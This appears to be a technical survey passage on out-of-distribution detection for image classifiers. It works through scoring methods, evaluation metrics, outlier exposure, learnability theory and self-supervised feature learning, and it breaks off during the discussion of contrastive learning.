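# Out-of-distribution detection without real outlier data: learned representations, extra classes and synthetic features

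## The detection problem and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier knows. A classifier in use will sooner or later receive such an input. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, give the examples of a self-driving car that encounters a deer and a lung-disease model, built on older data, that receives a case of COVID-19. An ordinary classifier assigns even these inputs to one of its known classes, often with high confidence. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and either accepts an input as in-distribution (ID), meaning that it belongs to one of the training classes, or flags it so that a person or a safe default can take over.

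Novelty detection, anomaly detection and open-set recognition are closely related to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find that methods in these fields often have much in common but differ in how researchers test them. For open-set recognition, researchers usually train a model on some classes of a dataset and treat the remaining classes as unknown, whereas for OOD detection they usually take the unknown inputs from another dataset.

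### A ten-class classifier and a wolf

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the rest, and a standard network labels about 95% of the test images correctly. Suppose someone shows this classifier a photograph of a wolf, which belongs to none of the ten classes.

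The network first turns the image into a feature, a vector of perhaps 512 numbers. Its last layer then computes from the feature one raw output per class, the logits f_1 to f_10. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_10))

A detector gives each image x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the detector accepts the image as in-distribution (ID); otherwise it flags the image as out-of-distribution (OOD). Setting the threshold requires no outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice of choosing λ so that the detector accepts a large share of ID images, typically 95%.

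### Why the classifier can be sure of a wrong answer

The most obvious score is the classifier's own confidence, but this can be misleading. The ten probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier has to divide all of the probability among its ten classes even when the image shows the wolf. Giving each class 10% would be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but classifiers aren't ordinarily trained to do this. The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 5, the dog probability is about 148 times the cat probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

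*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying an input by an ever larger factor almost always pushes a ReLU network's largest probability towards 1. ReLU units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, so the network computes a single linear function within each region of its input space. As the factor grows, the input ends up in one region and stays there, and the gaps between the logits grow in proportion.

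It is unclear how much this explains about the wolf, because pixel values have a maximum and nobody can scale a photograph up without limit. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) asks instead why softmax confidence works as well as it does. Leaving out the bias term, each logit is the product of the feature's length, the length of that class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Unfamiliar images tend to lack the patterns that the network's filters respond to, which makes the feature shorter, and they show familiar patterns in odd combinations, which makes the angles wider. Both effects usually lower the confidence.

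The arrangement of the classes also affects detection. Pearce and colleagues froze the last-layer weights of a small digit classifier in several configurations and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy stayed near 99.5% in every case, but detection was good only when the frozen weights were evenly spread or when the last layer was trained too. Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect unknown inputs.

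Pearce and colleagues measured why confidence fails and found that extrapolation into empty regions matters less than overlap, where the features of OOD images fall among those of the training classes. Overlap is the more serious problem because no score computed from a wolf image's features can separate it from dog images if those features fall in the middle of the dogs' features. The only remedy is a network that produces different features.

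### Five scores from a trained classifier

A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained classifier without retraining it. Three of the standard scores use the logits and two use the feature.

**Maximum softmax probability** (MSP) is the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, simply the confidence in the predicted class:

S(x) = max_k p_k

**Maximum logit** skips the softmax:

S(x) = max_k f_k

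In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the largest logit as the score for classifiers with hundreds of classes. Many of those classes look alike, so a classifier may split its probability among several of them and give a familiar image a low MSP. The largest logit is not affected by this splitting.

**Energy** takes all the logits together. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k / T), where T is a temperature parameter. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so the score is the negative energy. With T = 1 this is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

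S(x) = −E(x) = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_10))

The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, and this subtraction cancels any shift common to all the logits. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for every other class, while the wolf has 6, 1 and −4, each lower by 4. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so both images are classified as "dog" with 99.3% probability and MSP cannot separate them. The maximum logits, 10 and 6, do separate them, as do the energy scores, 10.007 and 6.007. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

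Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would make it the natural quantity to threshold. I would put less weight on this theory than on the measurements, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves that loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly force the wolf's logits to be lower overall, though they often are in trained networks.

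**Mahalanobis distance** compares the feature z with the training classes directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features scatter around their class means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

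S(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse of Σ makes a step in a direction where the training features vary little count for more than an equal step in a direction where they vary widely. The method models each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for all classes.

**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour** (KNN) drops that assumption, which Sun and colleagues had tested and found false for the features of their network. They scale every feature to length 1, measure the Euclidean distance from the test feature to each of the stored training features, and sort the distances:

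S(x) = −r_k(x), where r_k(x) is the k-th smallest distance

For CIFAR-10, k is set to 50 so that one stray training image close to the wolf image cannot make the wolf look in-distribution. However, the detector has to keep the training features in memory.

Logit scores and distance scores fail in different regions of feature space. MSP flags the wolf only if the wolf's feature lies closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all the training features do. A distance score flags it if the feature lies anywhere outside the training clusters.

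### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two metrics as the most widely used in the literature. Both are easy to compute on a small example with 20 ID images, whose scores are 3 and every whole number from 5 to 23, and five OOD images, whose scores are 1, 2, 4, 5.5 and 8.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. With 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, there are 100 pairs. All 20 ID images score higher than the OOD images at 1 and 2, 19 score higher than the one at 4, 18 score higher than the one at 5.5, and 15 score higher than the one at 8.5. In total, 92 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

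FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Here the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID images, which puts the threshold at 5. It then also accepts two of the five OOD images, those at 5.5 and 8.5, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so a poor probability can still be a usable score. The digit classifier gave the noise images 91% confidence, but it still ranked them below real digits often enough for an AUROC of 90%. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, which depends on the few lowest-scoring ID images. If the ID score of 5 in the example is changed to 3.5, AUROC falls from 92% to 91%, while FPR95 rises from 40% to 60%.

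The same thing happens with real detectors. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five OOD datasets, Sun and colleagues report an FPR95 of about 38% for both energy and Mahalanobis distance, but an AUROC of 93.1% for energy and 86.5% for Mahalanobis distance. The FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance also varied widely between datasets. It was 9% on house numbers and 84% on photographs of places.

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, and in practice OOD inputs may be rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector uses the threshold from the first example, where it catches 60% of OOD inputs. It raises six correct alarms and about 500 false ones. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic in such cases and recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the share of alarms that are false.

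### Which group is "positive"?

Papers differ on which group they treat as positive, and so on what counts as a true or false positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC the same. Doing this does change FPR95.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as positive, as Liu and colleagues do, so FPR95 measures the share of OOD inputs mistaken for ID. *What Information Matters?* and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead define it as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets the threshold to catch at least 95% of the anomalous inputs, then counts the clean inputs wrongly flagged as anomalous.

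In the worked example, catching 95% of five OOD images means catching all five. To do that, the detector must flag every image scoring up to 8.5, including the ID images at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Those are five of the 20 ID images, or 25%, whereas the other definition gave 40% for the same detector and scores.

Some papers report 100% minus the ID-positive FPR95, which is 60% in the example. Lee and colleagues call this the "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate". *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) fixes false alarms on ID inputs at 5% and reports the share of OOD inputs caught, which is the same quantity. Below, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted unless otherwise noted.

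### Near-OOD, far-OOD and covariate shift

The wolf is a near-OOD input because it belongs to none of the ten classes but looks much like one of them. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD because it differs from the training images in both its subject and its low-level patterns. A blurry photograph of a dog shows a covariate shift, meaning that its appearance has changed but its class hasn't. It is neither near- nor far-OOD, and a good system should still accept it and label it "dog".

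The shared benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests all five scores on the same kind of CIFAR-10 classifier. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 |
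| k-th nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 |

Every score does worse on near-OOD inputs, and the three logit scores perform almost equally. With only ten distinct classes, the classifier rarely splits probability between similar classes, so the maximum logit has little advantage over MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues also found little difference on CIFAR-10 (90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit), but on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%.

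The Mahalanobis result is a reason for some caution about the original claims. With small adjustments to each input and scores combined from several layers, Lee and colleagues detected 96.4% of house-number images while accepting 95% of ID images, up from 54.5% with the plain distance. In the benchmark, the combined version reached only 60.43% AUROC on near-OOD and 73.90% on far-OOD, well below the plain distance. Tuning may be part of the reason, because Zhang and colleagues list that paper among those that chose settings on test data. However, Lee and colleagues also report that tuning on ID data alone preserves the performance.

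Covariate shift also makes detection harder. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images to the ID side of a test on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points. Many detectors respond to an unfamiliar look as well as to an unfamiliar class, so they will reject a blurry photo of a dog, a known class, along with a photo of a wolf, an unknown one.

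### Changing the training

A post-hoc score can use only what the classifier already computes, so researchers also change how the classifier learns. In outlier exposure, they collect real images from outside the ten classes and train the classifier to be uncertain on them. Others train the network to learn better features, for instance by drawing each class into a tighter cluster, so that wolves and dogs are less likely to get similar features. A third approach adds an extra class, an eleventh output for inputs that belong to none of the ten. A fourth replaces real outliers with pseudo-outliers, which are synthetic images or feature vectors, often made from the training data.

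## Training with real outliers, and the assumption that must replace them

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named outlier exposure (OE) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For CIFAR-10, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, and trained an existing classifier for ten more passes through the data. They kept the training and test outliers separate because the classifier should also recognise kinds of outlier it has never seen.

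### Two losses and their effect on the logits

For an ID image x with label y and an outlier x′, the OE loss is

L = −log p_y(x) + λ · H(x′), where H(x′) = −(1/K) · (log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's K probabilities and the uniform distribution, which gives each class 1/K. Its minimum is log K, or 2.30 for ten classes, reached when all the probabilities are equal. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

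The wolf from the previous section had logits of 6 for dog, 1 for cat and −4 for each of the other eight classes, which gives H = 8.51. The gradient of H with respect to the logit f_k is p_k − 1/K. This is 0.89 for dog and about −0.1 for each of the other classes, so a training step lowers the dog logit and raises the other nine. The loss pulls the logits towards each other but doesn't directly move their average, because the ten gradients add up to zero.

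As a result, equal logits of any size minimize the OE loss. If every logit is c, every probability is exp(c) / (10 · exp(c)) = 0.1, and H is 2.30 whether c is −50, 0 or 10. But the energy score is c + 2.30, so a wolf with ten logits of 10 would score 12.30, higher than the 10.007 of the dog photograph in the previous section. An energy detector would rank the wolf as more familiar than the dog, even though the wolf's logits minimize the OE loss. MSP, the score Hendrycks and colleagues used, separates the two easily, at 10% for the wolf and 99.3% for the dog.

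Liu and colleagues instead train the energy itself. They choose two margins, m_in and m_out, with m_in the lower, and add this penalty to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1:

L_energy = max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

An ID image adds to the penalty only if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only if its energy is below m_out. (Liu and colleagues list their trial values the other way round, −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, but the formula creates a gap only if m_in is the lower.)

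With illustrative margins of −10 and −5, the dog's energy of −10.007 adds no penalty, while the wolf's energy of −6.007 adds 1.01. The gradient of the energy with respect to f_k is −p_k, so training mostly lowers the wolf's dog logit. But lowering all ten of its logits by 1.007 would also remove the penalty, and the classifier would still call the wolf a dog with 99.3% confidence. Making the logits equal would remove the penalty only if each were at most 2.70. Since OE constrains only the differences between an outlier's logits and the energy loss constrains only their overall level, it makes sense to pair each loss with its own score.

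### What a collection of outliers costs

Both losses improve detection considerably on the usual benchmarks, but Salehi and colleagues point out that somebody has to scrape, curate or download the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 of the Tiny Images worked almost as well as the whole collection, so the number of images is not the main difficulty.

The variety of the outliers matters more. A classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 finer classes, hardly improved when trained with outliers from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes reached an average area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%. With 30 classes it reached 85.1%, and adding more classes barely helped.

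Outliers can also be too easy to tell apart from ID data. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images with added noise as outliers, the classifier learned to recognise the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. On text, detection improved significantly after they processed the outlier documents to look more like the ID documents. Without this step, a superficial cue could be enough to tell the two apart.

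Training with real outliers also requires removing ID images from the collection. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues first removed the CIFAR images. This doesn't remove other photographs of dogs, which a web collection is bound to contain. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) treats such a collection as a mixture in which a share π consists of true outliers and the rest follows the ID distribution, and aims to train on the mixture directly, without cleaning it first.

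The leftovers do more damage when they all come from one class. Suppose they make up 10% of the outlier set and λ is 0.5. If they are spread evenly over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the label "dog" has a weight of 1 for a clear photograph of a dog, and the uniform target has a weight of 0.05. The loss is then lowest at a dog probability of (1 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 1.05, or 96%, which does little damage because all classes are equally affected. If the leftovers are all dogs, the uniform target has a weight of 0.5 for dogs, because dogs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. The best dog probability falls to 70% while frogs can still reach 100%, so ordinary dogs would begin to look like outliers.

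An outlier set may also contain many more examples related to some classes than to others. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) addresses this imbalance by penalising outliers from the over-represented group more strongly. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a benchmark whose unlabelled outlier set contains ID images by design, so the model has to separate them from the real outliers by meaning.

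Even a true outlier may have the wrong target. A wolf looks much more like a dog than like a truck, but the uniform target gives both classes the same probability. *AOE* (2026) argues that uniform targets shrink the margins too much and make ID images and outliers harder to separate. It instead proposes using the classifier's own prediction for each outlier, softened by a learned temperature, as the target. This helps less when the outliers are far from every class, because the softened predictions are then nearly uniform.

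A collection of outliers can also become unavailable. Tiny Images was the standard choice until its creators withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out that it contained offensive images. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) switched to OpenImages for their main experiments. They still reported results with Tiny Images in an appendix so that they could compare their detectors fairly with earlier ones.

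The hardest problem is that nobody knows in advance which outliers a classifier will meet. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, calls the assumption that the OOD distribution is known and labelled at training time strong and "operationally demanding". *AP-OOD* (2026) makes the same point about text, where researchers commonly use a large web corpus in place of the unknown inputs. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen collection of outliers may miss the fine distinctions that near-OOD detection requires.

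*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that OE improved detection on most benchmarks with unknown classes but didn't help with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look very different from natural photographs. OE also lowered accuracy under covariate shift. The features that separate ID images from one group of outliers often fail to separate them from another.

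### An ideal discriminator learns a ratio

Bitterwolf and colleagues explain why the choice of outliers matters so much. Suppose a discriminator learns to tell ID inputs from training outliers, and that it has unlimited data and does this as well as possible. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the probability densities of the two groups, and let ρ be the number of outliers per ID example in training. By Bayes' rule, the discriminator's output is

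P(ID | x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + ρ · p_out(x)) = 1 / (1 + ρ / r(x)), where r(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x)

The ideal discriminator's output increases with the ratio r(x). AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so using r(x) directly as the score gives the same results. Changing ρ changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

This score depends on the density of the training outliers just as much as on the density of the ID data. Take inputs that are single numbers, with ID inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1), and training outliers from N(4,1). The logarithm of the ratio is

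log r(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = 8 − 4x

| Input x | ID density | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0001 | 24 |
| 0 | 0.3989 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | −8 |

An input at −4 is about 3,000 times less likely under the ID distribution than one at 0, but the ideal discriminator gives it a higher ID score. The score keeps rising as x moves away from the training outliers, even far outside the ID data.

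A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts everything below 1.645. If the outliers encountered during use come from N(4,1), the detector works almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.9% and an AUROC of 99.8%. If they come from N(−4,1), it accepts practically all of them and the AUROC is 0.2%, much worse than guessing. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the discriminator is already optimal for its training task.

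Varied outliers help. If half the training outliers come from N(4,1) and half from N(−4,1), the log-ratio becomes 8 − log cosh(4x), which is highest at 0 and falls on both sides, reaching −7.3 at −4 and 4. On a line, two groups of outliers are enough to surround the ID data. A 512-dimensional feature can differ from the training features in many more directions, and the training outliers would have to cover every direction in which real outliers may lie.

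The same failure occurs with images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages. Its FPR95 was 0.00% on the OpenImages test set but 84% on CIFAR-100. The MSP of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 60% on CIFAR-100.

OE is less exposed to this failure than a pure discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the probabilities that minimise its expected loss (with λ = ρ) are

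p_k(x) = P(ID | x) · P(k | x, ID) + (1 − P(ID | x)) / K

where P(k | x, ID) is the probability of class k if x is an ID input. The MSP is therefore high only when the input looks ID compared with the training outliers and also clearly belongs to one class. An image that resembles neither the outliers nor any particular class can still get a low score. For energy training, by contrast, the ideal negative energy rises in a straight line with P(ID | x) and ignores how clear the class is. In the same experiment OE accepted 54% of CIFAR-100 images and the energy-trained network 66%, which fits the theory, although the networks also differed in how long they trained with outliers.

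If contamination makes up a share 1 − π of the outlier set and follows the ID distribution exactly, the ratio becomes 1 / (1 − π + π / r(x)). This still rises with r(x), so an ideal discriminator would rank every input as before. Such contamination therefore does harm through finite data and imperfect training. If dogs make up a larger share of the contamination than of the ID data, however, the ideal ranking itself changes.

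A detector that estimates only p_in(x) needs no outlier data, but it still makes an assumption about outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by their density is equivalent to discriminating ID inputs from uniform noise, because r(x) is proportional to p_in(x) when p_out is constant. This works well for inputs on a line, where the input at −4 correctly gets a low score. It works poorly for images, because a network can separate photographs from noise without learning anything that distinguishes a dog from a wolf. The assumption also depends on where the density is measured, since a uniform distribution over features may correspond to something quite different from the noise images that make up a uniform distribution over pixel values.

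### What ID data alone can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn from ID data alone to detect every kind of outlier, and they work out which restrictions would make the task possible.

In their setting, a domain D is a mixture of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. An algorithm A receives n labelled ID examples S and returns a rule from a fixed set H, such as all the rules that one network architecture can represent. The rule assigns an input to a known class or flags it, and its risk R_D is its average loss on the mixture. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if some algorithm satisfies

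E[R_D(A(S))] − inf R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

for every domain in the set, where inf R_D(h) is the lowest risk that the rules h in H can approach. The bound ε(n) has to be the same for all the domains.

If ID and OOD inputs may overlap and every domain is possible, detection is not learnable unless all the rules in H accept exactly the same inputs. For example, with ID inputs from N(0,1) and OOD inputs from N(4,1), the rule with the fewest errors accepts x below 2.00 if half of all inputs are OOD, below 2.55 if 10% are, and below 1.45 if 90% are. The ID examples look the same in all three cases, so no algorithm can use them to determine which cut-off is best, or whether the outliers lie at 4 or at −4.

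Fang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. The risk of a fixed rule is linear in the share of OOD inputs, so learning is possible only if the lowest achievable risk is linear too. It is not linear if the ID and OOD distributions overlap and H contains some rules with no ID risk and others with no OOD risk.

**When they cannot overlap.** Detection is still not learnable over all domains with separate ID and OOD regions if H meets three conditions:

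- for every input, some rule in H flags it;
- H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way;
- there is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule in H can accept.

Networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when the inputs are continuous. For fully connected ReLU networks, and for MSP and energy detectors built on them, Fang and colleagues show that some architecture makes detection learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (They also assume that confusing two known classes costs no more than flagging a known input.)

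Digital images satisfy this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. But with a single known class, H would have to contain almost every possible way of dividing those images into accepted and flagged ones, which is far more than any practical network can represent.

Ranking inputs is no easier than choosing a threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to AUROC. Detection can fail even when the number of possible inputs is finite, if there are at least (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7) of them and the scores are flexible enough to rank any chosen input below all the others. Here d is the VC dimension of the pairwise comparisons that the scores can produce. The number of possible images exceeds this bound for any network that could be built.

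The positive results on learnability all restrict the possible domains. If there are finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when H meets a condition that Fang and colleagues call compatibility. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution and any tolerance, a single rule in H comes within that tolerance of the lowest ID risk and also of the lowest OOD risk for every OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution.

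Fang and colleagues also study far-OOD detection, where the ID and OOD regions are more than some distance τ apart. Here the k-th nearest neighbour detector does learn the task as the amount of data grows, if the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are themselves learnable. They leave open when it is feasible to detect near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with ID inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learning by allowing the number of examples needed to differ from one domain to another. Separate regions are still not enough, but they become enough with any one of these additions:

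- a gap of more than τ between the ID and OOD regions;
- an ID density, or an OOD density, that changes smoothly (in mathematical terms, Hölder continuity);
- an ID distribution that has a density and fills a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Their basic algorithm accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the assumption and the training examples could have produced it. With a gap of τ, it accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest, which makes it the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1.

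These theorems concern the worst case over a whole set of domains, so they don't imply that a detector must do badly on photographs of wolves. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems also apply to OE if the outliers met in use can be anything, because the fixed collection of training outliers is then just part of the algorithm. Training on real outliers helps to the extent that they resemble the ones met in use.

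### The assumption behind each approach

A method without real outliers therefore has to assume where outliers lie, either openly by creating pseudo-outliers or implicitly through its features and score.

| Approach | Where outliers are assumed to lie | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Features from self-supervision | Away from the training features, once the network has learned more about images than the labels require | The network learns nothing about the property that distinguishes wolves |
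| Supervised contrast and prototypes | Outside compact clusters, one for each class | Wolves fall inside the dog cluster |
| Extra class without real outliers | In the same regions as the pseudo-outliers used to train it | Wolves lie on the dog side of the learned boundary |
| Pseudo-features from low-density regions | At the edges of each class, whose shape the method has estimated | The estimated shape is wrong |
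| Mixed or moved training features | Between known classes, or a short step away from them | Outliers differ from the classes in some other direction |
| Image generators and pretrained models | Among the images or concepts that the outside model can supply | The outside model has never learned about such inputs |

The first two approaches usually rely on distance, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that all distance methods need some geometric separation between ID and OOD data. Training can create that separation only if the network keeps the information that distinguishes OOD inputs from ID ones.

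The assumption is easier to see for pseudo-features. *GAMR* (2026) describes the best-known method, Virtual Outlier Synthesis, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples outliers from its low-density regions. In the example on the line, these samples would lie on both sides of the ID data and so correct the mistake at −4. They would not help detect outliers at 0.5, where most of the ID data lie.

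Adding an extra class does not by itself specify where outliers lie. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal probability for this class is 1 − P(ID | x), which depends on the same density ratio as before, so the examples used to train the class determine what it detects. Pretrained models may have learned from real images well outside the ID classes, so using them may bring in outside data indirectly.

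## Features learned by self-supervision

The ordinary classification loss doesn't require a network to learn how wolves differ from dogs. To classify CIFAR-10, the network has to separate dogs from nine other classes, and a few properties may be enough for that. Suppose muzzle length alone separates every dog in the training set from every other animal. A network that represents muzzle length but not leg length can then label the training images perfectly, but it will give a wolf with a dog-like muzzle the features of a dog, even if the wolf's legs are longer.

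Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain this with the information bottleneck, a principle that describes learning as a trade-off between predicting the label and compressing the input. If X is the input, Y the label and D the learned representation, training maximises

I(D; Y) − β · I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the cost of retaining information. Once muzzle length has settled the label, recording leg length adds to the cost and brings no benefit. In Zhao and Cao's own example, a network recognises dogs by the head and ignores the body, so an image of something else with a trace of a dog's head can get a confident "dog".

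One proposal is to train a second network to recover the class information that the first one leaves out, I(X; Y | D). But in the muzzle example, muzzle length already determines the label, so this quantity is zero. The features that distinguish a wolf may not help the network tell the ten classes apart, so it helps to train on a task other than classification.

Self-supervised learning uses tasks whose answers come from the images themselves. Nobody has to label anything or collect outliers, and solving a good task requires more information about an image than predicting its class does.

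### Predicting rotations

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to predict rotations as well as classes. They rotated each training image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the network had to identify each rotation. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but the network needs information about shape to detect that the zebra is upside down.

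The network has two heads that share the same feature. One outputs the class probabilities p_k, the other four rotation probabilities q_r. If R_r(x) is the image x turned by r, the loss is

L = −log p_y(x) − Σ_r log q_r(R_r(x))

At test time, the detector turns the new image in the same four ways and combines both heads:

S(x) = KL(U ‖ p(x)) + ¼ · Σ_r log q_r(R_r(x))

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities are from the uniform distribution U. It equals H(x) − log K, where H is the cross-entropy from the OE loss. The second term is zero if the rotation head is certain of all four correct answers, and negative otherwise. (Hendrycks and colleagues print the rotation term with the opposite sign, which would make the two terms work against each other.)

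The dog photograph and the wolf from the first section have the same class probabilities, so the first term is 6.20 for both. If the rotation head gives the correct answer a probability of 95% for each copy of the dog and 60% for each copy of the wolf, the scores are 6.15 and 5.69. The scores differ in this way only if the wolf's orientation is harder to judge, which it may not be, because an upright wolf looks much like an upright dog.

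The results fit this concern. Average AUROC over eight OOD datasets rose from 91.4%, with the MSP of an ordinary classifier, to 96.2%. It rose from 87.9% to 97.4% on textures and from 91.9% to 98.9% on house numbers, but only from 87.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. FPR95 on CIFAR-100, with OOD as the positive group, fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%. The comparison changes both the training and the score, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better features.

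Hendrycks and colleagues also tested one-class detection, in which a network trains on a single CIFAR-10 class and has to flag the other nine. There are no class labels, so the network learns to predict rotations and small horizontal and vertical shifts. It reached an average AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a network trained with real outliers from Tiny Images. Training the self-supervised network with real outliers as well raised its AUROC to 95.6%. On 30 ImageNet classes, the self-supervised network reached 85.7%, while the network trained with outliers reached 56.1%.

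These comparisons are less favourable to self-supervision than they look, because the network trained with outliers was a two-class discriminator. Such a network lacks the partial protection that a multi-class OE classifier has against new kinds of outlier. The discriminator still did better than self-supervision on airplanes (87.6% against 77.5%), perhaps because airplanes appear at many angles in photographs.

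Rotation prediction also made the classifier more robust to covariate shift. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, while accuracy on clean images changed little. The rotation score may still penalise altered images of known classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) reports a correlation above 0.88 between classification accuracy and rotation accuracy across test sets, which suggests that rotation errors become more common on these images too.

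### Contrasting two views of an image

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise an image after random changes. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes two views of each image by cropping, flipping, changing the colours or converting to greyscale. The network maps each view to a vector z, usually by passing the view's feature through a small extra network. Training moves the vectors for two views of the same image closer together and those for different images further apart.

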